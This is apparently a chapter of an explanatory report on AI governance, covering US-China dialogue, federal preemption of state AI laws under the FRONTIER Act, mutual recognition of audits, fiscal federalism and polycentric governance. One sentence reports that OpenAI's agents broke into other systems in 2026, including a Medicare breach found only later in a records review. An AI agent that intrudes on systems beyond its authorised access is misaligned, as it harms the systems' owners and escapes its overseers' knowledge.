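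The coalition model gives a reason to doubt that a small agreement will grow, since its group of three stays at three however long it lasts. Growth requires something that changes the payoffs. A register might do this because much of its benefit goes to the organisations that take part. If filing a plan lowers a company's payoff by 0.2 and seeing the other plans raises it by 0.3, the company will join even without a penalty for staying out. Each new member also makes the register more useful to the next. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a ban on training, which lowers a leading company's payoff far more and benefits outsiders without their having to take part.

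A register might make everyone feel safer than they are if companies file impressive plans that they can't carry out. Mengesha suggests that companies could post a bond and lose it if they fail to act as promised. That would make the plans more believable, but it would also raise the cost of joining, which is low only while companies lose little by breaking their promises.

Governments can also start small by bringing in many countries but asking little of them at first. A framework convention sets out general aims and leaves binding duties to later protocols. The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer set no binding limits on the chemicals that damage it, but its members later adopted such limits in the Montreal Protocol. Finke warns that ozone depletion was slow and roughly steady, whereas AI improves fast and at an accelerating rate. He would therefore impose restrictions immediately and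 postpone only the decision about when to lift them.

### What governments have agreed

Scher and colleagues sketch a gradual route to their agreement. The US and China would begin with joint declarations, such as a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against power grids or hospitals. They would then open secure channels between officials, exchange confidential information about their most important systems and give notice of large training runs. Limits and inspections would follow.

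By late 2026 the two governments had taken a few of the early steps. After President Trump's summit with President Xi Jinping, the US announced on 25 September that the countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement the next day used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). A meeting in Shenzhen in November produced a statement on human involvement in military decisions. The US and China had already reached an understanding in 2024 to restrict AI control over nuclear weapons.

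An incident channel can prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power company's network, as OpenAI's agents broke into other systems in 2026, Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government. A quick message could explain what had happened. But a government can only pass on what it knows, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach only later, when it reviewed its records. To be useful, the channel needs an agreed definition of an incident, a deadline for reporting one, and laws in each country that make companies report incidents to their government.

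The Shenzhen statement raises a similar difficulty, because human involvement could mean that a person selects every target, or only that a person could cancel an attack an AI had planned. These are very different safeguards, and neither leaves traces that a satellite or a chip inspector could check. The statement also concerns how armed forces use AI, so it doesn't limit how powerful a model either country may train.

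The United Nations has taken the opposite approach, with wide membership and light duties. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, its members committed to creating an independent scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly established the panel in 2025, along with a regular dialogue among governments. The panel assesses evidence but cannot set rules. Scholefield and colleagues relay other researchers' advice that the panel should cover AI's benefits as well as its risks, to give more countries a reason to engage.

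An agreement between the US and China could therefore have a real effect, but so far they have agreed mainly to talk. The UN can't bind the US or China, the two countries that matter most, even though it includes nearly every country. The UN panel could still help them reach an agreement by giving them an assessment of the danger that neither has to take from the other's scientists.

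## When wider rules override or contradict local ones

A national law or an international agreement may cancel the rules that smaller jurisdictions already have, or repeat them in a slightly different form. Two governments may also require the same company to do incompatible things, or one government may restrict a product that people in other countries depend on.

### Three kinds of conflict

**Contradictory duties** are duties that a company can't meet at the same time. At a panel in December 2026, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a US trade group, gave the example of laws that require online services to verify users' ages while limiting the personal information they may collect or keep (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Suppose one rule requires a chatbot company to keep proof that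 each user is an adult, and another forbids it to store identity documents. Keeping a copy of a user's driving licence would break the second rule, but deleting it may leave the company unable to prove that it checked.

A company can sometimes get around such a contradiction. An outside service could inspect the licence and send the company only a confirmation that the user is over 18. This works only if the law requiring proof of age accepts the confirmation and the law restricting data does not forbid it.

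**Duplicated duties** are compatible, but a company pays more than once to meet them. Suppose a safety framework costs 10 units to prepare for the first state. If every other state requires nearly the same document, and each adds half a unit, complying in all fifty states costs 34.5 units. If the requirements differ enough that each state adds 6 units, the total is 304. The cost therefore depends heavily on how much the laws differ, as well as on how many there are.

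**Blocked protection** occurs when a wider rule forbids a smaller jurisdiction to protect its own people better. Lawyers call it preemption when a higher-level rule displaces a lower-level one. A wider rule can be a floor, which lets lower levels be stricter, or a ceiling, which doesn't. The US federal minimum wage is a floor, because states may set a higher one. States sometimes impose ceilings too. When Illinois passed its frontier law, it stopped its cities and counties from making their own AI rules.

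Companies have good reason to complain about contradictory and duplicated duties, because they pay for them. But when a wider rule blocks a stricter local law, companies can save money, while residents lose the protection that law would have given them.

### From a moratorium to a bill

The main American dispute over state AI laws began in 2025, when the House of Representatives put a ten-year moratorium into a large budget bill. It would have stopped states and local governments from enforcing any law that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, without replacing those laws with federal safety rules. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, forced the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

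President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the order, which told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. It repealed no state laws, so a state could keep its law if it was willing to give up the money and fight a lawsuit.

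On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework for a federal AI law and asked Congress to pass one. The Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* explains how the framework would divide authority. States could still enforce general laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. They could also decide where to allow data centres and how their own agencies buy AI. They couldn't regulate AI development, or penalise a developer when someone else used its product to break the law.

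Congress can expressly preempt, or override, state law by including a clause that does so. Even without such a clause, a court can find a state law impliedly preempted because it conflicts with federal law. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's AI Act as impliedly preempted wherever they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. The statement would give the agency's view, which a court could reject, but it might still discourage a state from enforcing its law.

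By then Colorado had rewritten its act. The original, passed in 2024, required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

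The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reported that a state task force was already preparing amendments with advice from businesses and consumer groups.

In Utah, federal officials opposed a state AI bill while it was still in the legislature. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, had proposed requiring frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a House committee without dissent. The White House then told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate. Fiefia beat a sitting senator in a primary that June with 69.5% of the vote, and he plans to reintroduce the bill.

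### The FRONTIER Act and its section 9(b)

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft Great American AI Act that would have put a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI. In return, the largest developers would have had to publish safety frameworks and undergo an independent audit every six months.

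Readers disagreed about which state laws the draft would displace. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would leave laws such as Illinois's in place. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that it could preempt the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) paraphrases Trahan's own office as saying that those laws "would be federalized".

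The two representatives then split the draft into smaller bills. On 23 July they introduced the one on catastrophic risk as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) forbids states to impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosure of information about catastrophic risks
- audits and other outside checks related to those risks
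- reports of safety incidents to a government

States would keep laws that don't target AI developers, rules for the people and companies that use AI, laws protecting minors, and control over their own purchases. The clause covers fewer subjects than the June freeze, but section 9 has no expiry date. It also wouldn't end the contradiction Schruers described, because states could still legislate on age verification.

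In exchange, the bill would create federal duties for large frontier developers. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), they would have to publish a safety framework and undergo an independent audit every year. The very largest would also have to hire a licensed organisation to assess their safety work continuously. Fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation, so a violation that lasted thirty days could cost $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million under California's law.

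State attorneys general could request the reports and sue developers under the federal law. But if the federal attorney general sued first, a state couldn't bring a case over the same violation, and if the federal suit came second, the state's case would pause until the federal one ended. States would therefore lose the power to write rules in the three areas but keep a limited power to enforce the federal ones.

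The wording leaves at least two problems, one of which is the word "new". California's law was already in force when Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill, so a state could argue that its existing obligations aren't new and therefore survive. Trahan's office says the clause targets the existing laws of all three states, which suggests that "new" was meant differently, and a court might have to decide.

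The other is timing, because the Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks and the rules for licensing assessors. If preemption began at enactment, developers could spend half a year or more without a working state law or a complete federal one. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute praised the bill but asked Congress not to preempt state laws until their federal replacements are ready.

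On 19 November, after the midterm elections, Trahan published a new outline that turns section 9(b) into a floor. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that state laws more protective than the bill would stay in force. She hasn't released the full text.

### One audit rule under a ceiling and a floor

If Congress passes the bill, federal law will require large frontier developers to have one audit a year. Whether a state can then enforce its own audit rule will depend on what that rule requires and on whether the federal law is a ceiling or a floor.

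| Hypothetical state rule | Ceiling (section 9(b) as introduced) | Floor (Trahan's November outline) |
|---|---|---|
| **An audit every six months** | The state can't enforce it; developers have one audit a year | The rule stands; developers have two audits a year |
| **An audit every two years** | The state can't enforce it; developers have one audit a year | The rule gives way; developers have one audit a year |
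| **An audit every two years, but with surprise inspections** | The state can't enforce it; developers have one audit a year | Unclear, because the rule is laxer in one way and stricter in another |
| **A yearly audit for smaller developers** | The state probably can't enforce it; those developers may have no audit | The rule probably stands |

If a fault appears at a random time, the next audit comes six months later on average when audits are yearly, and three months later when they are twice a year. Under the ceiling, the state's residents would be warned three months later on average, even if every developer could easily afford the second audit.

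A weakness of floors is that somebody has to decide which law is more protective, and the surprise-inspection rule shows why that can be hard. Frequency is easy to compare, but no simple scale combines it with surprise. The bill could leave that decision to a court or a federal agency, or it could require comparing the laws one requirement at a time. Under the second approach, the state would keep its surprise inspections and developers would follow the federal schedule for ordinary audits.

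As worded, the bill would stop states from ordering catastrophic-risk audits of some smaller developers, even though federal law wouldn't require those audits either. The bill's yearly audit applies only to frontier developers that had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. But section 9 defines an AI developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns a model, so a state couldn't order an audit of a company that had spent $900 million.

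A federal ceiling can be higher than what states now require. California and New York require no independent audits, and Illinois's don't begin until 2028, so the bill as introduced would add protection in every state. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, said the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". This objection is strongest for future rules. If auditors discovered in 2029 that one visit a year was too few, Illinois couldn't require a second, and any change would have to come from Congress or the Commerce Department.

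### Industry's case: the cost of many laws

Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says the bill would prevent "a patchwork of state regulations". MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that Representative Erin Houchin, another Republican, has warned that fifty different state laws could make the US fall behind China. Schruers made a more limited argument to the December panel, saying that preemption isn't a goal in itself and that companies want one consistent standard. He thinks inconsistent laws burden small businesses most and may lead some services to leave a state.

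In November 2025, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which he expects because companies would adopt AI faster. If preemption produced only a tenth of that revenue, the total would fall to about $95 billion.

The estimate isn't independent and relies on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It measures the effect on the federal budget, not what a company spends to comply with fifty laws. It also doesn't fit the FRONTIER Act well, because section 9(b) covers three subjects and would leave many state AI laws in place. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, but states enacted only 131 of them. Faveri and colleagues found that state AI legislation up to then had mostly concerned how governments themselves use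 AI.

For frontier developers, compliance costs may be small compared with what they spend on AI. Suppose all fifty states had frontier laws that each cost a company $100,000 a year. Over three years, the company would pay $15 million, or 1.5% of the $1 billion it must spend to count as a large frontier developer under the bill. A startup with a $2 million budget couldn't survive annual costs of $5 million, but it isn't training frontier models. The small-business argument is therefore much stronger against differing state rules for ordinary AI products, and section 9(b) largely leaves those rules in place.

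### The states' case: experiment and speed

Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy", where legislators can try different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. Audit requirements partly support his view. California's governor vetoed one in 2024, Illinois enacted one in 2026, and the FRONTIER Act now includes one. In *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, Hendrix (2026) notes that DLA Piper's lawyers also saw the influence of the three state frontier laws in the June draft.

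But so far Congress has borrowed the states' ideas rather than their results, and Illinois's audits won't produce any evidence before 2028. Unlike a failed experiment with school timetables, a state's failed experiment on catastrophic risk would also harm people in other states.

The argument from speed has more evidence behind it. Eleven bills from the June package cleared a House committee in July, but by mid-September none had reached the floor. None of the three December panellists was confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. States have already passed three frontier laws. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, warning that companies would use such a provision to get state measures struck down in court. Fiefia, who also signed, told the panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The same objection is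 stronger against section 9, which would last until Congress repealed it.

Fiefia also said that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states deal with matters such as child safety, deepfakes and fraud. Section 9 draws a similar line, but it would block the core of his Utah bill, which required safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers. His bill is consistent with his division of roles only if states regulate catastrophic risk temporarily, until Congress acts.

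### The privacy advocates' case: who has the authority

EPIC's executive director, Alan Butler, argues that only Congress can override state laws and that the administration has been trying to do so itself. After the executive order, he wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". EPIC made the same argument about the FTC's proposed statement.

This argument is strong against an order or an agency's opinion, but it doesn't apply to the FRONTIER Act, because preemption under section 9(b) would come from a statute passed by Congress. Butler's objection to a statute is therefore about its content. He wants Congress to match the strongest protections in state law. Courts could then use ordinary conflict preemption to settle any remaining direct contradictions, and Congress wouldn't need to preempt other state laws.

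Congress can also decide more openly than a task force or a court. In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Jung (2026), of the Washington think tank TechFreedom, argues that preempting state laws will take a bipartisan compromise even with all three federal branches involved. The 99–1 vote shows that preemption had little support when it offered nothing in return.

### What the midterm result changes

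*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats that month, against 173 for Republicans, and a 56–44 Senate majority. From January they can decide which bills get hearings and votes. This makes a broad freeze on state laws much less likely and improves the chances of Trahan's floor.

Democrats can't easily pass the bill alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and Democrats are four short. President Trump could also veto the bill. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted, so Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

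Obernolte hasn't signed on to Trahan's changes. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without him, and that her new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI helps build its successors. If Congress doesn't pass the current bill before its term ends in early January, someone will have to reintroduce it.

Which committees will lead is also undecided. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected speaker, hasn't ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee chairs oppose one. Industry's response is uncertain too, because a floor would preserve some of the variation companies want to remove.

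Meanwhile, the states may keep passing laws. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more states. If several states copy the same frontier law, compliance will be cheaper and the argument for a ceiling will be weaker. If each state adds its own definitions and deadlines, industry's complaint about a patchwork will be more convincing.

### When one country's rule burdens others

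No body like Congress can settle the conflict when it is between countries. The US order that led Anthropic to temporarily withdraw two models in June 2026 was aimed at foreign nationals, but it also affected Americans because the company couldn't check users' nationality. Americans could complain to their representatives, but foreign customers had no vote in the US and no obvious way to object.

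A government can approve such a measure even when it does more harm than good overall. Suppose restricting a model prevents 8 units of harm at home and 6 abroad, but deprives users of 3 units of benefit at home and 15 abroad. The government compares only the domestic effects, 8 and 3, and issues the order. For everyone combined, the order prevents 14 units of harm but removes 18 units of benefit. If the model were dangerous enough that restricting it prevented 20 units of harm abroad, the order would benefit foreigners too.

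Better nationality checks would spare domestic users, but they could place contradictory duties on companies. A company would need passports or similar records from its customers, and European privacy law limits the personal data it may collect.

American rules on chips reach into other countries in a similar way. Chinese AI developers had been renting restricted chips in data centres outside China. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close that loophole. A data centre in Southeast Asia may lose a customer because of a decision in Washington, even if its own government does not object.

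Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would give the US a formal procedure for some restrictions of this kind. The commerce secretary could suspend or limit a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and could restrict its use by particular "categories of persons". A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after finding again that the danger existed.

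Developers could ask for a hearing, where the department would have to justify a provisional order. Congress would receive a copy of each order within three days. Section 8 does not require similar notice to foreign governments or give foreign customers their own hearing. It also would not stop the government from restricting a model for reasons other than catastrophic risk.

### Identical rules, mutual recognition or a common floor

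Faveri and colleagues use the term "regulatory interoperability" to mean deliberate overlap and consistency between different authorities' rules. The aim is to make trade easier and stop companies from seeking out the most lenient regulator. Governments can pursue interoperability by adopting identical rules, accepting each other's rules, or agreeing on minimum standards.

Suppose a developer sells in five countries, and each requires an audit that costs 10 units. Two of the countries also require their own extra test, which costs 2 units.

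| Arrangement | Developer's total cost | What happens to the extra tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate rules** | 54 | Both survive | The developer pays for five similar audits |
| **Identical rules** | 10, or 14 if they include both tests | All five countries must choose together | A mistake affects all five |
| **Full mutual recognition** | 10 | The developer can avoid both | The laxest country can set the standard for all |
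| **Common floor only** | 54 | Both survive | The developer still pays for five similar audits |
| **Common floor with recognition of the basic audit** | 14 | Both survive | Somebody must judge whether the basic audits are equivalent |

Identical rules remove contradictory and duplicated duties, but governments have to agree on every detail, and a country that wants more protection must first persuade all the others. Common minimum rules are easier to agree on because governments only have to settle the minimum. They let each country add stronger protections, but do not by themselves remove duplicated duties.

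Mutual recognition means that one jurisdiction accepts compliance with another's rules as good enough. It lets countries keep different laws while a company does the compliance work only once. Deciding what counts as good enough is difficult.

In *Beyond the AI arms race*, Turobov (2026) proposes judging rules by what they achieve. He and his colleagues analysed 1,041 policy documents from major international bodies and found that bodies with very different members repeatedly arrived at similar aims. He calls mechanisms functionally equivalent if they serve the same aim, and argues that governments can cooperate on this basis without making their laws alike.

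Turobov's main example is transparency. APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, stresses that human officials should keep the final say over decisions made with AI. ASEAN, a group of Southeast Asian countries, wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them. The African Union wants explanations that fit local culture. The G20, a group of major economies, relies on shared principles. Turobov says all four approaches open AI decisions to examination, challenge and correction.

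That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The earlier report, *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025), drew on 327 documents from these four forums. A language model helped with the first round of coding, and researchers checked the quotations and developed the themes by hand. The documents can show governments' stated aims, but not whether a person in Jakarta or Lima is equally well protected.

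Suppose an AI system rejects a woman's loan application. Under a notification rule, she learns that AI was involved and can complain, but perhaps nobody checked the decision first. Under a human-oversight rule, an official may have checked it, but she may never learn that AI was involved. A regulator could reasonably want both protections and refuse to accept one in place of the other.

The idea of functional equivalence is weakest for data rules. APEC and the G20 favour letting data cross borders, while the African Union wants states to control data generated on their territory. Turobov and colleagues admit that these approaches "cannot be merged into one single policy framework", but still call them functionally equivalent because each suits the needs of its members. But if one country requires a company to share its data abroad and another forbids the same data from leaving, the company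 cannot obey both, even if each rule makes sense domestically.

Mutual recognition of audits works better when regulators can measure how well the audits detect faults. Two countries could give their auditors the same set of test models with known faults. If both countries' auditors caught about 90% of the faults, each country could safely accept the other's audits. If one country's auditors caught only 50%, recognising their audits would raise a faulty model's chance of passing from 10% to 50%, and developers hiding faults would have a reason to get their audits there. Mutual recognition therefore needs a common minimum detection rate to be safe.

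The same combination could work for federal and state rules. If Trahan's floor becomes law, a state that wants an audit every six months could count the yearly federal audit as one of the two and require only one more.

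## How to decide which problems belong at which level

Common minimum standards and mutual recognition help governments cope with different rules, but someone still has to decide which rules should differ. Economists have studied a similar choice inside federal states, such as whether a town, a province or the nation should run the police. Using a theory called fiscal federalism, they weigh how well a policy fits local needs against how far its effects spread.

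### The decentralization theorem

The economist Wallace Oates stated the main result, the decentralization theorem, in 1972. Suppose a public service benefits only the people in the area that provides it, and costs the same whether local or central government supplies it. Then letting each local government supply the amount that suits its residents is at least as good as having the central government supply the same amount everywhere. It is better whenever people in different places want different amounts.

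The theorem assumes that a central government treats every area alike. Oates (2002), in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, gives two reasons why central governments usually do. They rarely know what people in each area want, and even when they do, political pressure for equal treatment makes it hard to give one area more than another.

Spillovers weaken the case for local control, because a local government tends to ignore effects on outsiders. Oates therefore recommends the lowest level of government whose territory contains both the benefits and the costs of a policy. By this guideline, a city could decide whether its schools use AI to mark essays, but it shouldn't decide alone how well a developer must protect a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

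### Two regions and one rule

Suppose two regions regulate AI on a strictness scale from 0 to 10. Considering only the effects on themselves, people in one region want a strictness of 2 and people in the other want 6. Each region's loss is the squared difference between its actual strictness and the strictness its people want.

If each region sets its own rule, neither loses anything. Under a uniform rule of 4, each region loses 2² = 4, for a total of 8, so the uniform rule is better only if it removes more than 8 units of spillover harm. This loss grows quickly as the regions disagree more. If their preferred rules are d apart, the best uniform rule is midway between them and the total loss is d²/2, which is 2 for a gap of 2 and 32 for a gap of 8.

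A uniform rule doesn't always remove spillover harm. The result depends on whether the two regions' shared protection is determined by their total effort, the lower of their two efforts, or the higher.

| Arrangement | Strictness in each region | Loss from poor fit | Sum | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Each region chooses** | 2 and 6 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| **Uniform rule of 4** | 4 and 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
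| **Common floor of 4** | 4 and 6 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| **Uniform rule of 6** | 6 and 6 | 16 | 12 | 6 | 6 |

If protection depends on the sum, a uniform rule of 4 causes a loss of 8 units and adds no protection. If it depends on the laxer region, the rule doubles protection. If it depends on the stricter region, the rule makes everyone less safe. In this example, a floor of 4 protects people at least as well as the uniform rule in all three cases, with half the loss.

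A payment can sometimes replace a common rule. Raising the lax region's strictness from 2 to 3 costs it 1 unit, from 3 to 4 costs 3 more, and from 4 to 5 costs another 5. If each step is worth 4 to the strict region, that region could offer 3.5 per step. The lax region would take the first two steps, and both regions would gain. Central governments do something similar with matching grants, which cover part of the cost of a local service that also benefits outsiders (Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart, 2024, *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century*).

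When nobody uses payments to correct spillovers, the strength of the spillovers determines which level should handle a problem. Agrawal and colleagues cite a model by Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate in which two communities want different amounts of a public good. In that model, local provision is better when spillovers are weak, and central provision is better when they are strong.

This result has an exception that matters for AI. *Revisiting the “Decentralization Theorem”* (2007) shows that stronger spillovers can sometimes favour local control, if local governments would provide more than the central one. Suppose that, acting alone, the two regions would choose effort levels of 2 and 6, but a world body that needs everyone's consent would settle on 3 for both. If total protection is the sum of their efforts, it falls from 8 to 6, and the loss does more harm the more each region depends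 on the other's efforts. Chatham House (2026), a British think tank, warns of this danger at the United Nations, where decisions by consensus may sink to the lowest common denominator.

Supporters of central rules also fear a race to the bottom, but the evidence Oates reviews is mostly reassuring. In the 1980s the Reagan administration handed some environmental management to the states, and the handful of studies of that period found no fall in environmental quality or in spending on pollution control. A few found signs that standards had risen. But those studies concern factories, which are much harder to move than online services.

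### Subsidiarity and the burden of proof

Subsidiarity is the principle that a higher authority should act only where lower ones can't do the job well enough. Under European Union law, in areas where the Union doesn't have exclusive authority, it may act only if member states can't sufficiently achieve an aim themselves and the Union can achieve it better because of the scale or effects of the action.

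The philosopher Andreas Follesdal describes the principle in *Subsidiarity* as a rebuttable presumption in favour of local control. Anyone who wants to centralise a power has to show that doing so would achieve certain aims better. Subsidiarity therefore adds a default to the comparison of outcomes in Oates's theorem, so that the power stays local when the comparison is uncertain.

That default is sensible for most uses of AI, because a country that waits for proof can correct its mistake later. It is harder to defend for irreversible harms, since the proof might not arrive until the disaster happens.

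A problem can also meet only one of the two conditions. For example, no single country can stop all others from training a dangerous model, but no world body can currently do so either. Subsidiarity then leaves the task with countries that can't complete it. The principle guides who should hold a power, but it doesn't ensure that anyone is able to use it.

### Learning, mistakes and delay

The two-region example assumes that both regions already know which rule they want. With AI, governments are often guessing. Suppose a new type of audit rule has a 30% chance of working well. If every country adopts the same rule, the chance of finding one that works is 30%. If five countries try different rules with independent chances, the chance that at least one works is 83%, and the other countries can copy it. Trying different rules only helps if somebody measures the results and countries are willing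 to change their rules.

A single worldwide rule can also spread a mistake. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) recounts that the Montreal Protocol encouraged industry to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Almost thirty years later, governments agreed to phase those down. The paper uses the case to criticise fragmentation, because no body had authority over both ozone and climate. The case seems to support both points. The protocol's wide reach multiplied the side effect, and a body with a wider mandate might have noticed it sooner.

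Central institutions can also be brittle. If any given regulator has a 40% chance of failing, for example through lobbying, a world with one regulator has a 40% chance of being left without a working one, while a world with five independent regulators has about a 1% chance. Cihon and colleagues add that a public failure by a flagship AI body could discredit later, better proposals.

Agreements among many countries also take time. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26%. The trade round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to cut tariffs by 38%. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight years to enter into force.

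Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year. Local rules could lower the chance to 1.6% immediately, and a treaty could lower it to 1% once in force.

| Policy | Chance of a disaster within ten years |
|---|---|
| **No rules** | 18.3% |
| **Nothing until a treaty takes effect after eight years** | 16.6% |
| **Local rules only** | 14.9% |
| **Local rules now, and a treaty after eight years** | 13.9% |
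| **Nothing until a treaty takes effect after two years** | 11.4% |
| **Local rules now, and a treaty after two years** | 10.7% |

Local rules alone are better than waiting for the treaty if the treaty takes more than about six years. Whether the treaty comes quickly or slowly, using both is best if the local rules don't delay it or make it less likely.

### Who gets a say

The fairness of a global rule depends on how it is made. If the region that wants a strictness of 6 writes the rule for both regions, the total loss is 16, and the other region bears all of it.

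Few countries play a real part in existing AI initiatives. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by a UN body he worked for. It found that only seven states, the wealthy members of the G7, were party to all seven of the most important initiatives, while a hundred others were party to none. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also finds that only a few states take part actively and continuously.

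A single world body might make this better or worse. Cihon and colleagues point out that when forums are scattered, poor countries can't afford to send experts to every meeting. One body would be cheaper to attend. It would also give lobbyists a single target, although the richest companies can already afford to lobby at every forum.

To include more countries, negotiators often have to ask less of them. The Paris Agreement on climate change contains few legal obligations, partly so that the US could join without a Senate vote, but the US later left. Cihon and colleagues expect a central AI body to face the same choice between strong rules and wide membership.

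Equal votes among governments wouldn't settle who holds power over AI, because, as Chesterman observes, a few private companies decide what to build, how quickly, with which safeguards and when to release it. In the Global Digital Compact, UN members committed to making their digital laws comply with human rights law, but only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights.

### An authority strong enough to enforce rules everywhere

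Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the strongest argument for worldwide enforcement. Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn useful technologies and a few dangerous ones. A "black ball" would be a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. His best-known example is a hypothetical world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home from simple materials.

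In such a world, partial enforcement isn't enough. If one person in ten million would use the bomb, a world of eight billion people contains 800 who would, and a system that stops 99% of them still leaves eight. Bostrom concludes that if such a technology exists, civilisation could survive only with far better preventive policing, stronger global governance, or both, depending on the type of threat. His example of such policing is a device that everyone would have to wear so that the authorities could watch for forbidden activity.

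Bostrom acknowledges that the same tools could help a despot rule permanently, and he doesn't claim that governments should build them now. The economist Bryan Caplan had already explored this danger in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). Totalitarian states have existed alongside freer and richer ones, whose example undermined them. A world government would have no such neighbours, so a tyrannical one might last much longer.

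Suppose a worldwide authority would cut the chance of a catastrophe this century from 10% to 2%. If permanent tyranny is just as bad as the catastrophe, the authority is worth creating only if it raises the chance of tyranny by less than about 8 percentage points. Nobody can estimate well how much the authority would reduce the first risk or increase the second. The argument for it also depends on whether there is a technology that would, by default, destroy the civilization that invents it, and "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" leaves that question open.

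For now, training limits need much less surveillance than Bostrom's example, because few people own enough advanced chips to be covered by the MIRI team's draft. But if algorithms keep improving, the limits will eventually have to cover ordinary computers to stay effective. A treaty made soon could therefore be less intrusive than one made after ten more years of progress, unless its members keep tightening it.

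### Ostrom's case for many centres of authority

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom argued that the choice between local governments and one central authority is too narrow. Her alternative was polycentric governance, in which many authorities of different sizes make rules independently but take account of one another. A city, an industry body, a country and a treaty organisation could all belong to the same system.

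Ostrom's evidence began with American cities. In the 1950s, many scholars thought metropolitan areas with dozens of small governments were chaotic and should merge them. She and her colleagues compared police departments serving similar neighbourhoods and never found a large one that gave residents better direct services than the smaller ones nearby. Large units were still useful for some tasks, but small and medium ones were necessary too.

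Ostrom (2010), in *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change*, applied this experience to the climate. More than 1,000 American mayors had pledged to cut emissions without a global treaty, although conventional theory predicts that nobody will make sacrifices for a shared good unless an outside authority forces them to. One reason for the pledges is that many of these efforts also bring local benefits, such as lower energy bills and cleaner air. Patching a hospital's computers is a good AI equivalent, because the hospital benefits regardless of what anyone else does.

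Ostrom's optimism depends on people understanding the problem, knowing who else is involved, and being able to build trust and return each other's cooperation. In *A polycentric approach for coping with climate change*, Ostrom (2009) adds that information networks and monitoring at all levels should link the smaller units.

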